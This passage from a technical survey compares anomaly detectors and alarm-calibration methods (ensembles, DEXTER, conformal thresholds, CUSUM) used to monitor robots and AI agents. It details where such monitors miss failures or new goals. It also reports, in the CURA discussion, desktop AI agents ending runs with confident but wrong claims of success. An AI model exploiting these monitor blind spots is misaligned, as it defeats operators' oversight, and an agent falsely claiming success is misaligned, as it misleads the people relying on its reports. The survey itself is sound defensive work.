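Haider and colleagues trained an agent on each of four simulated control tasks and recorded 50 normal runs, using 45 to train the ensemble. In the test runs, they introduced a disturbance at a random moment and kept it until the end. They changed the mass of the robot's body, pushed on one part of it, or altered the agent's actions by scaling them, adding a constant or adding noise. The table shows AUROC for severe disturbances.

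| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, smallest error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble, surprise | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble, variance of predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The agent corrected for the disturbances, so the states stayed close to normal and the isolation forest had little to detect. The ensemble also received the agent's commands, so it could detect that they no longer had their usual effects. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, comparing each transition with its nearest neighbours in the normal data worked just as well as the ensemble.

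Surprise was less accurate than the smallest error, particularly on HalfCheetah, whose state has 23 variables. With so many variables, even normal outcomes can have very low probability density, and tiny prediction errors distort the score. The variance of the predictions was the least accurate of the ensemble's scores. Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often make similar, overconfident errors in anomalous states.

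The ensemble did little better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.58) on minor disturbances, which changed most settings by about 1%. These disturbances hardly affected the agents' rewards, so missing them may not matter much. The isolation forest scored 0.23 on CartPole, far below chance. Each run begins with a short phase in which the agent steadies the pole. States from this phase are rare in the data, so the forest gave them higher anomaly scores than the disturbed states that came later.

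### Anomalies that persist over time

The ensemble also struggled when a sensor's readings drifted gradually, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks largely overlooked such anomalies. Many used noise that was independent at each step, whereas dust on a camera lens causes similar errors for a long time.

A detector that predicts only one step ahead can miss sensor errors that are correlated over time. Suppose a robot's position sensor normally has independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The measured movement between two steps includes both errors, so its error has a standard deviation of about 14 cm. If dust gives successive errors a correlation of 0.95 without making them larger, they mostly cancel when one position is subtracted from the other, and the standard deviation falls to about 3 cm. The one-step predictions may then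 look better than usual, even though the robot's estimated position can be wrong in the same direction for many steps.

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, uses a window of the last 10 states. For each state variable, it calculates hundreds of features of the window, such as the variable's extremes, number of peaks and autocorrelation. A separate isolation forest for each variable scores its features, and the anomaly score A is the average of these scores.

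A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up evidence with a cumulative-sum rule called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Ā is the average score on normal runs. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. If Ā is 0.40, the threshold is 0.50 and the score stays at 0.45, S grows by 0.05 per step and triggers an alarm on the 11th step. A rule that judged each step separately might never react to 0.45.

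Nasvytis and colleagues chose their detector's threshold to give false alarms in 1% of normal runs, but their published pseudocode would exceed this rate. During calibration, the running sum can fall below zero, while the deployed detector resets negative sums to zero. The deployed sum is therefore never lower than the calibration sum and is often higher.

Nasvytis and colleagues tested DEXTER with noise that was independent at first and became correlated partway through the run. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with noise in the underlying state. On CartPole with noisy observations, it scored between 0.81 and 0.93, while the ensemble scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Nasvytis and colleagues state that the size of the noise stayed the same. But if the random part of their formula stayed the same, a correlation of 0.95 would make the noise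 about 3.2 times as large and DEXTER's task easier.

On Haider and colleagues' disturbances, the results were mixed. The table gives averages over the five disturbances on CartPole.

| Detector | Minor, AUROC | Severe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| DEXTER | 0.75 | 0.62 |

With CUSUM added, the ensemble detected each severe CartPole disturbance within three steps on average. DEXTER+C took 50 to 69 steps for four of them and never detected the external push.

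Oddly, DEXTER did better on minor disturbances than on severe ones. This may be because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a detector that ranks anomalies below normal steps, with an AUROC of 0.25, appears as 0.75. Haider and colleagues' isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.23 on minor CartPole disturbances, which would become 0.77 under this convention. DEXTER's apparent success may thus partly reflect the unusual start of each run. An observer without labelled anomalies could not know in advance whether high or low scores indicate anomalies.

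*DEEDEE* replaces DEXTER's features with two per window: the average and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. It matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with noisy observations and 10 of 12 with noisy states, and trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. This suggests that simple summaries can capture most of what these benchmarks test.

Neither DEXTER nor *DEEDEE* compares commands with their effects, so neither can attribute an anomaly to the environment. An unusual series of positions may instead come from the robot's own behavior, such as patrolling a doorway. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) likewise infers changed transitions from sequences of states, but it assumes that the agent's policy stays fixed, which our observer cannot assume.

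### Judging single states

Some detectors ignore transitions and judge each state separately. One example is MDX, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It represents a state by features x from the last hidden layer of the agent's policy network, and groups normal states by the action the agent chose. For each group, it calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

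(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

This distance accounts for how features vary together. High speed may be normal in the middle of a corridor, and being near the wall may be normal at low speed, but high speed near the wall gets a high score. A robust version estimates μ and Σ from the most compact subset of the data, so outliers have less influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on Atari games, using equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. On Breakout, the ordinary version recognised deliberately manipulated images with 95.3% accuracy, but its accuracy on images from another game, Asterix, was close to chance, at 50.4%. The robust version scored 92.6% on the manipulated images and 90.6% on those from Asterix.

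Single-state detection can't reveal a slip in the corridor, because a robot that commands right in cell 2 and stays there is still in a normal cell. Without access to the agent's network, the observer would need features from another source, such as a cloned policy. But a feature distance can show when an agent has entered unfamiliar states, which helps the observer decide whether to trust a transition model.

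### Choosing the commands

InterSAD, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, sends the same kind of input to many systems and learns which inputs to send. An encoder summarises each system's response, and a second network learns to choose inputs that make these summaries as similar as possible. Since most of the systems are normal, the normal responses become alike and the faulty ones stand out.

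In one test, 10% of 1,000 simulated robots had slightly oversized limbs, such as 50 mm instead of 46 mm for HalfCheetah. After 10 commands, InterSAD had an AUROC of 0.930 for HalfCheetah and 0.999 for the other two robot types. Random commands followed by an isolation forest scored between 0.77 and 0.82. InterSAD requires control of the robots during both training and testing, so a passive observer cannot use it. Even an observer with that control would lose the evidence about the agent's goal by replacing the agent's commands.

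### When a new goal looks like a changed environment

A transition model learned from normal agents is unreliable for places and commands that those agents avoid. If an agent with a new goal visits those places or uses those commands, the model's errors may make it look as if the environment has changed when only the goal has.

This can happen with a simple counting model. Suppose the observer has no data for the storeroom and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to a move and a slip. Either outcome has a surprise of 0.69, about twice the normal average of 0.33. A robot that spends its time in the storeroom would have high transition surprise even if it never slipped.

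Neural networks can make a worse mistake by ignoring the command entirely. If normal robots always command a move to the right, a network can fit the data perfectly by always predicting a movement of 1 m to the right. When a robot with a new goal commands left and moves 1 m left, the prediction is wrong by 2 m. All five networks in an ensemble could learn to ignore the command in this way, so their predictions would agree and give no sign of being unreliable.

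Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, observed a similar failure with a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. They trained the model on runs without collisions. Near the obstacle, these runs contained many states but little variety in steering, because most other steering choices would have caused a crash. The model therefore underestimated the effects of steering differently. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as Yu and colleagues made larger changes to the steering commands. A score based on the distance from predicted states to normal ones stayed below the alarm threshold on average.

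They also derive a condition for such failures. If changing the command by one unit changes the true outcome by at least m and the predicted outcome by at most L, then changing the command by d produces a prediction error of at least (m − L)d minus the prediction error at the original command. They propose training the model to respond more strongly to commands for which it has plenty of data. This makes unfamiliar commands easier to detect but does not ensure accurate predictions for them.

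In the benchmark tests of the ensemble, DEXTER and *DEEDEE*, the experimenters changed the environment or its observations but never gave the agent a new goal. A high AUROC on those tests therefore does not show how often a detector would mistake the effects of the agent's choices for a change in the environment.

### Checking coverage

The most direct check is to score a transition only if the normal demonstrations contain enough examples of the same command in similar states. Checking the state alone is not enough, because a network might have been trained on thousands of visits to cell 3 without a single left command there. In continuous problems, the observer can measure the distance from each state-command pair to its nearest neighbours in the demonstrations. This distance should use the pair rather than the predicted next state, because Yu and colleagues' results show that the predicted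 next state can look normal even when the command was not.

The observer can also subtract the model's expected surprise from the measured surprise. In the familiar corridor, the expected surprise is 0.33 and the robot with the faulty wheel measures 1.09, so the excess is 0.76. In the storeroom, the expected surprise is 0.69 and the excess is 0. This correction works for the counting model because that model assigns equal probabilities when it has no data, but it won't work for a network that assigns high probability to the wrong outcome.

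It then helps to compare errors in familiar and unfamiliar situations:

- If familiar commands in familiar places have unusual effects, the environment or the agent's body has probably changed.
- If errors occur only in unfamiliar situations, the observer should treat the cause as unknown and look at the agent's choices for signs of a new goal.

The order of events can also help distinguish a new goal from a faulty wheel. A robot with a new goal will often make an unusual choice before it reaches the storeroom and the prediction errors begin, whereas one with a faulty wheel may slip first and change its commands afterwards. This is only suggestive, since a robot may also change course in response to something the log omits. Recordings of a normal robot in the storeroom would be better evidence, if the observer can get them.

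Restricting the score to familiar situations misses some real changes. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that a change is invisible if the old and new transition probabilities agree for every state-action pair the agent visits, as with the closed bridge the taxi never tried to cross. A robot with a new goal might be the first to expose a fault that affects only left commands. But without normal data on those commands, the observer could not tell the fault from an error in the model.

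### Methods with guarantees

Several recent methods offer guarantees about false alarms, and some also help with the coverage problem. *DARLING* (2026), a learning algorithm for environments that change over time, runs separate change detectors for each state and action. In an unchanged Markov environment, repeated outcomes of the same action in the same state are independent, whatever policy led the agent there. A new goal therefore changes how often each detector receives data but not the distribution of that data.

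The probability of any false alarm is at most the sum of the detectors' individual false-alarm probabilities. A corridor with 100 cells and two commands needs 200 detectors, so each can have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.00005 to keep the total within 1%. But each detector gets little evidence. If slips normally occur 10% of the time, five slips in a row on the same command in the same cell would be needed to reach that level. Nine slips scattered over 20 steps would trigger no alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a fault. Combining the evidence from all familiar pairs would be more sensitive.

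*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors prediction systems by repeatedly betting that new data will differ from the old. If nothing has changed, a bettor who starts with 1 unit cannot expect to profit, so the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. The method adjusts for mild shifts in the inputs. If it raises an alarm while a separate monitor finds no shift in the inputs, the response has probably changed. It can also flag inputs that are too far from the original data to adjust for.

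An observer could treat the state and command as the input and the next state as the response. A new goal would then shift the inputs, while a slippery floor would change the response. However, Prinster and colleagues designed the method for prediction systems. Its guarantee requires either data whose order does not matter or a correct model of how the inputs shift. Successive states in a trajectory depend on one another, so the guarantee does not automatically apply.

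Other guarantees cover detection speed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount to the delay. The proof requires a parameter to be set below the difference between the old and new behaviour, and an observer would have to guess that difference. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (2025) bounds false alarms and delay for a CUSUM rule that compares the old transition model with the new one, but our observer has no recordings to learn the new model from.

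A guarantee of detecting anomalies is harder to justify. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, say that their detector, COTD, guarantees a chosen detection rate. It uses five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state and sets its threshold from their errors on normal transitions. Those errors don't show how large the errors on anomalies will be, so the guarantee also requires assuming that anomalies produce errors at least as large as normal transitions do.

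Guaranteeing a high detection rate also entails many false alarms, as Prashant and colleagues acknowledge. For a 95% detection rate, the published algorithm sets the threshold so low that 95% of normal errors exceed it. The algorithm raises an alarm only when the errors of all five autoencoders exceed the threshold, but even if those errors were independent, this would happen on 77% of normal transitions.

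COTD detected altered environments better than earlier methods across all thresholds. Its AUROC on LunarLander was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the ensemble and 0.66 for DEXTER. But COTD is poorly suited to distinguishing a new goal from a changed environment, because it predicts the next state from the current state alone. If normal robots in cell 3 nearly always move to cell 4, a robot that commands left and moves to cell 2 looks anomalous even though its command worked. COTD also deliberately combines unfamiliar states and altered environments in one score, so its alarm does not show which occurred.

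## Turning features into an alarm

To turn features such as action optimality and transition surprise into an alarm, an observer has to decide which combinations of values count as normal, how many steps to judge at once, and how extreme a score must be to trigger the alarm.

### Drawing the normal region

OIL-AD passes its two features to an isolation forest, a collection of random trees. Each tree takes a sample of the data, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part the same way. Nasvytis and colleagues, who use the same algorithm in DEXTER, explain that its main assumption is that anomalous points are easier to separate from the rest, so they end up alone after fewer splits.

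The sample below contains four normal runs of the corridor robot and one run with two misplaced left commands.

| Run | Action optimality | Sequential association | Probability of being alone after one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Normal 2 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Normal 3 | −0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Normal 4 | −1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Suspect | −6 | 0 | 82% |

A split on action optimality isolates the suspect if it falls between −6 and −1, a probability of about 83%. A split on sequential association does so if it falls between 0 and 0.80, a probability of 80%. The tree picks either feature with equal probability, so the split has about an 82% chance of isolating the suspect. The forest counts the splits needed to isolate each run, averages the count over all the trees, and gives the highest anomaly scores to the runs with the lowest averages.

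In OIL-AD, the trees are built only from normal trajectories, so every split lies within the normal range. If two suspects are below every normal value on both features, they take the same path through each tree and get the same score, even if one is at −6 and 0 and the other at −60 and −1. An operator with several alarms to investigate should compare the features themselves, because the forest cannot rank the most extreme cases.

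A one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead fits a smooth boundary around most of the normal points, and one of its settings limits the share that may fall outside. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. A ship 1 km from the nearest normal track may therefore be an outlier beside a busy route but not beside a quiet one.

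ECOD, short for empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection, scores each feature separately. If 2% of normal trajectories have an action optimality as low as the suspect's and 5% have a sequential association as low, the total score is essentially −ln 0.02 − ln 0.05, or 6.9. This is simple and fast, but it ignores combinations of features. If normal robots sometimes hesitate and sometimes slip but never do both in one run, ECOD may miss a robot that does both.

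### Four boundary models on the same features

Wang and colleagues tested all four methods on the raw recordings and again on OIL-AD's two features. Each cell shows the F1 score (%) on the raw recordings, then on the features.

| Dataset and anomaly | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | LOF | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, policy | 21.1 → 99.8 | 69.1 → 80.4 | 22.2 → 90.6 | 7.1 → 97.7 |
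| LunarLander, perturbed | 55.0 → 98.0 | 75.5 → 77.4 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 46.3 → 94.8 |
| Chengdu, policy | 35.4 → 80.4 | 62.2 → 74.1 | 42.7 → 66.4 | 25.3 → 79.6 |
| Chengdu, perturbed | 29.3 → 80.4 | 38.7 → 76.3 | 45.6 → 67.0 | 31.1 → 73.2 |
| AIS, policy | 19.2 → 39.6 | 18.8 → 24.7 | 27.6 → 21.1 | 26.4 → 28.0 |
| AIS, perturbed | 17.3 → 45.5 | 16.9 → 29.8 | 14.8 → 18.4 | 15.0 → 13.5 |

On the features, the isolation forest scored best in every test, although ECOD came within 0.8 points of it on Chengdu detours. The forest's lead was largest on perturbed ship tracks, where the one-class SVM caught more of the anomalies (92% against 76%) but only 17.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 32.5% of the forest's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forest can draw a more flexible boundary.

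The choice of features over raw inputs made more difference than the choice of method for drawing the boundary. Switching from raw inputs to features raised the isolation forest's average from about 30 to 74, while the averages of the four methods on the features range only from 58 to 74. The same switch nearly doubled the one-class SVM's score on perturbed Chengdu trips, from 38.7 to 76.3.

Wang and colleagues write that all the models did better with the features. Each model's average score did improve, but 3 of the 24 individual scores fell: LOF's on perturbed LunarLander runs and on ship detours, and ECOD's on perturbed ship tracks. The LunarLander perturbation is noise in the recorded states, which LOF can probably detect directly in the raw data. Reducing a run to two numbers discards some of that evidence.

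The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tuned every method for the best F1, as they later did with IHiD. One setting they tuned was the share of normal training windows that the isolation forest leaves outside its boundary, which they set to 0.8% for Chengdu, 4.5% for the ships and 0.035% for LunarLander. An observer with only normal demonstrations could not have chosen these values this way.

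### How many steps to judge

OIL-AD evaluates a window of the most recent steps in a trajectory and moves the window forward one step at a time. For the Chengdu taxis, the window covers 20 steps for action optimality and 15 for sequential association. For ships, it covers 40 steps for both features, and for LunarLander it covers 20 and 60 steps, respectively.

A short window can trigger an alarm sooner, but it contains less evidence. If three states come in random order, their values rise at every step one time in six, so a sequential association of 1 over three steps is weak evidence. A long window averages out such chance patterns but can also hide a brief change in behavior. The following table compares two robots in a corridor where normal robots command left 5% of the time. For each robot, it shows the share of normal windows that would contain at least as many left commands.

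| Departure | 10-step window | 100-step window |
|---|---|---|
| Four left commands in a row, otherwise normal | 4 left commands, 0.1% | About 9 left commands, 6% |
| Left 15% of the time throughout | 1 or 2 left commands, 9% or more | About 15 left commands, 0.01% |

We can detect the robot with the burst of left commands using the short window, but we need the long window for the one that hesitates slightly more often than normal throughout its run.

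When Wang and colleagues lengthened the action-optimality window from 10% to 50% of the average trajectory, perturbed anomalies became easier to detect and detours became harder. They suggest that the odd decisions in a detour are concentrated in a short period, whereas perturbations are spread throughout. Although the detours replaced 60% of each taxi or ship trajectory, the odd decisions could still cluster where a taxi turns off its route, because it may then drive normally along the wrong street. For sequential association, longer windows lowered the F1 score on perturbed Chengdu trips and raised it on perturbed ship tracks, so no single window length suits every dataset.

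*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares judging single steps, using a sliding window, and adding up scores from the start of the run. Judging single steps flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up scores from the start could be more accurate but was much slower, and it seemed to recognise failures mainly because they lasted longer. The sliding window was the best compromise.

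*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that longer windows reduced the number of alarms but increased the delay. When the change was a new reward function, the delay varied widely between training runs, so the average delay may poorly predict how soon an observer will notice a changed goal.

### Setting the threshold from normal trajectories

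Split conformal calibration turns an anomaly score into a decision with a chosen false-alarm rate. The observer divides the normal trajectories in two, trains the whole detector on one part and scores the other part, which contains n trajectories. A new trajectory then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The observer raises an alarm if p is no greater than the chosen rate α. With 999 held-out trajectories and a rate of 1%, this happens when at most 9 held-out scores are as high as the new one, since (1 + 9) / 1,000 = 0.01. The observer can also convert the rule into a fixed threshold by sorting the held-out scores from lowest to highest and taking the one in position

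⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990.

Any score above the 990th triggers an alarm. If the new trajectory is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 10 of these places trigger an alarm. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that this reasoning works for any scoring rule that stays fixed after training. They warn that the version of ECOD in PyOD, a widely used software library, does not meet this condition.

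The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% rate requires at least 99 held-out trajectories. Holding out trajectories is a problem when data are scarce. Setting aside 999 of the 1,291 ship voyages, for example, would leave only 292 to train the network. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that fit the detector several times so that the same data can be used for both training and calibration, but these methods have weaker guarantees.

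The 1% rate is also an average over the held-out sets the observer might have drawn. With any one set of 999, the actual rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With a set of 99, there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) uses a stricter rule to monitor AI agents that operate desktop software. The rule starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as long as a statistical test gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the limit. With 999 held-out trajectories and a 1% limit, it would allow only 4 held-out scores above the threshold, instead of 9.

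None of these guarantees covers missed anomalies. A detector that assigned scores at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and would catch 1% of anomalies. Contamination makes misses more likely. If the 10 highest-scoring trajectories of the 999 held out are anomalies, the threshold equals the lowest of those 10 scores, and the detector will miss any anomaly that scores below it.

### When normal behaviour shifts

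Conformal calibration assumes that the held-out trajectories and a new normal trajectory are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if the observer calibrates on summer voyages and then monitors ships in winter, or if the robots move to a new floor.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested failure detectors on two-armed robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The researchers calibrated thresholds on successful runs under ordinary conditions, then started some test runs with a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour. Many detectors flagged most of the successful test runs. These runs were often slow or jerky, so Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the alarms may have been justified. Kumar and colleagues found that their false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model planned the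 agent's work, although the scores still gave some information about failures.

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate with normal trajectories from the new conditions. If the mix of situations has changed but normal behaviour within each situation has not, the observer can instead give more weight to the held-out trajectories that resemble the new trajectories. This would work if more ships now used a route already in the held-out data, but not if they used a route that no held-out ship had taken.

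### Repeated checks

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to one decision per trajectory, but a sliding window requires many. A run of 60 steps contains 41 windows of 20 steps. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 34% of normal runs would trigger at least one. The true figure is lower because consecutive windows share 19 of their 20 steps, so their false alarms tend to occur together. But the run still contains three non-overlapping windows, which alone bring the rate to about 3%.

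Overlapping windows also make the calibration set look larger than it is. Cutting 25 held-out runs into windows yields 1,025 scores, but one unusual though harmless run could produce the ten highest.

The observer can avoid both problems by calibrating on the highest score in each run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that perform tasks such as picking up a needle. It ranks successful runs by their highest score and chooses the threshold with the same formula. The chosen rate then limits the probability of any alarm during a new successful run, however many windows the run contains. With images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of failures, with an average delay of 0.98 seconds, and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs.

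Huang and colleagues calibrate the wrist camera and a fixed camera separately, so at least one of the two alarms could go off in up to twice the chosen share of successful runs. The same applies to an observer with separate alarms for policy surprise and transition surprise. To keep the total within 1%, the observer could limit each alarm to 0.5% of successful runs, which moves the threshold to the 995th of 999 scores.

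Normal scores often change during a task, so a single threshold can be too strict at some moments and too lenient at others. In the pole-balancing tests, the isolation forest gave high scores to the first moments of ordinary runs. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time and calibrate it so that a successful run stays below it throughout with a chosen probability. This method suits robots that repeat one task on a similar schedule better than ships on voyages of very different lengths.

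Römer and colleagues compared this approach with a constant threshold and with a simpler rule that calibrates each moment separately. They averaged the results over target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average detection time, share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from peak scores | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Time-varying, whole run calibrated | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
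| Time-varying, each moment calibrated | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

Calibrating each moment separately gave the earliest alarms and the most detections, but it does not limit false alarms over a whole run. The share of successful runs flagged exceeded the target in all three cases, partly because the tests included unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

Checking a score repeatedly causes no more false alarms than checking it once at the end if the score can never fall as the trajectory grows, because the final score is then also the highest. *Online Learning and Sequential Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2014) bases such a score on the one-directional Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point of the new trajectory and the nearest point of an old one. Adding a point to the new trajectory can increase this distance but not reduce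 it.

Laxhammar and Falkman designed their conformal detector to work on unfinished trajectories and to replace ad hoc thresholds, which can lead to poorly calibrated alarm rates. The detector performed competitively on four labelled datasets with little tuning. It updates its training set as it runs, which helps it follow changes in normal traffic but could also lead it to treat anomalies as normal. If it used only positions, it would miss the patrolling robot, which never leaves the normal route.

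Screening many agents creates false alarms too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 normal taxi trips a day produce about 100 false alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of m trips, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k trips with the smallest p-values. This requires a large calibration set. With 999 held-out trips in that set, no p-value can be below 0.001, so for 10,000 trips and an α of 10%, the procedure flags either at least 100 trips or none.

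### Adding up evidence over time

Nasvytis and colleagues use CUSUM in DEXTER+C. CUSUM keeps a running total that resets to zero whenever it would go negative, and it doesn't need a fixed window. If the observer knows the probabilities before and after the change, the best measure of evidence is the logarithm of their ratio. For example, a robot might switch from commanding left 5% of the time to 40%. Each left command then adds ln(0.40 / 0.05), or 2.08, to the total, and each right command subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.60), or 0.46. After a single left command, five right commands return the total to zero. With an alarm threshold of 6.91, the commands right, right, left, left, right, left, left trigger an alarm at the last step.

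| Step | Command | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Left | 2.08 |
| 4 | Left | 4.16 |
| 5 | Right | 3.70 |
| 6 | Left | 5.78 |
| 7 | Left | 7.86 |

*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses the two standard measures of a change-detection rule: the average run length, which is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the expected detection delay. The threshold of 6.91 is ln 1,000, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps. The expected delay is about a dozen steps, and making false alarms ten times rarer would add about four more. A robot that takes 10,000 steps a day could trigger up to about ten false alarms daily, so a long-running monitor needs a much higher threshold.

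CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length, a result that *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) credits to Lorden and Moustakides. The result applies when the observer knows how the agent will behave after the change, which an observer with only normal demonstrations does not. Practical versions replace the log-ratio with an anomaly score and subtract a constant. Kumar and colleagues use

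Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k),

where Sₜ combines six signals, each measured relative to its usual value, and k is 0.5. The constant k, or slack, makes small deviations fade instead of accumulating.

A simple way to ignore brief spikes is to raise an alarm only when the score stays above its threshold for several frames in a row. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three.

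Kumar and colleagues tested their rule on 361 desktop tasks, 71 of which the agent failed.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures detected | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The last column includes only the failures that the monitor detected. The strictest limit appears to give the earliest warning, probably because it catches only long failures, which have more steps left when the alarm sounds. Delay figures are therefore hard to interpret without the detection rate. The monitor detected none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where runs typically ended quickly with a confident but wrong claim of success. Run length also explains much of its performance elsewhere. At the 10% limit, an alarm that sounded after a fixed number of steps caught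 34% of failures, compared with 41% for CUSUM on new data.

Betting methods like the one in *WATCH* limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In one version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the observer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each p-value p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so three in a row at the start raise it to 125, above the alarm threshold of 100. But p-values from normal behavior slowly reduce the stake. After 100 of them, it would typically be about 4 billionths, and the observer would need about 15 p-values of 0.01 to trigger an alarm. Restarting the bet at intervals makes later changes easier to detect. The limit on false alarms requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which is generally not true when windows overlap.

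### Responding to an alarm

An operator can investigate an alarm only if the log preserves what led to it. The log should include:

- the states, commands and resulting states, starting well before the window that triggered the alarm
- each feature, the score, the p-value and the threshold
- the time when the CUSUM total last rose from zero, which is an estimate of when the change began
- the versions of the controller, the detector and the calibration set
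- outside conditions, such as weather, crowds and closed routes

After an alarm, the operator should first look for missing records and clock errors, then check whether the calibration set covers the current conditions. If it does not, the p-value is unreliable. The operator should examine the features next, because an unusual policy and an unusual response from the environment need different repairs. If the detector infers rewards with several heads, strong disagreement between them suggests that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

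Xu and colleagues found that sudden rises in their score tended to coincide with visible events, such as a part slipping from the gripper. They suggest examining the recording around each alarm to identify the type of failure. The score alone may not be enough to identify it. When Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from their signals which failures a better plan would fix, the results were close to chance.

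Stopping the agent at every alarm can end runs that would have succeeded. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stopping at a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs would have cut the number of steps by 27%, but it would also have reduced the share of fully completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. When they let a stronger model step in after an alarm, it rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms by restoring a robot to an earlier state and measuring whether an intervention from there helps. For a robot working near people, stopping may still be the right choice.

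The operator should also record whether each alarm was justified. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 normal runs should produce about 10 false alarms. If there are 30, the threshold no longer matches current conditions, and the operator needs to recalibrate it on recent normal runs.

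## Testing a detector

An operator who checks every alarm learns what fraction are false, but learns little about the anomalies the detector misses. Measuring misses requires trajectories known to be anomalous. Mbuya and colleagues note that no public dataset of labelled trajectory anomalies exists, so researchers usually make their own by altering normal trajectories. The value of a test then depends on what they altered.

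### Manufactured anomalies and their labels

In their tests of OIL-AD, Wang and colleagues attribute "policy anomalies" to a different policy or intention and "perturbed anomalies" to disrupted transition probabilities.

| Test anomaly | How it was made | Label | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (taxis, ships) | A longer path replaces 60% of a normal trajectory | Policy or intention | The agent's choices |
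| Weaker agent (LunarLander) | Landings by agents that average 57 points, compared with 281 for the normal agent | Policy or intention | The agent's skill |
| Random actions (taxis) | A 40% chance of a random action at each step | Transitions | The agent's choices |
| Noisy states (ships, LunarLander) | Random noise added to the recorded states | Transitions | The recording |

The detours fit their label fairly well, since a driver who lengthens trips to raise the fare has a different goal, although a closed road could produce the same path. The weaker agents fit only half of it, because their policy is different, but if they trained on the usual landing reward, they have the normal goal and are bad at achieving it. Catching them is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch an agent that competently pursues a different goal.

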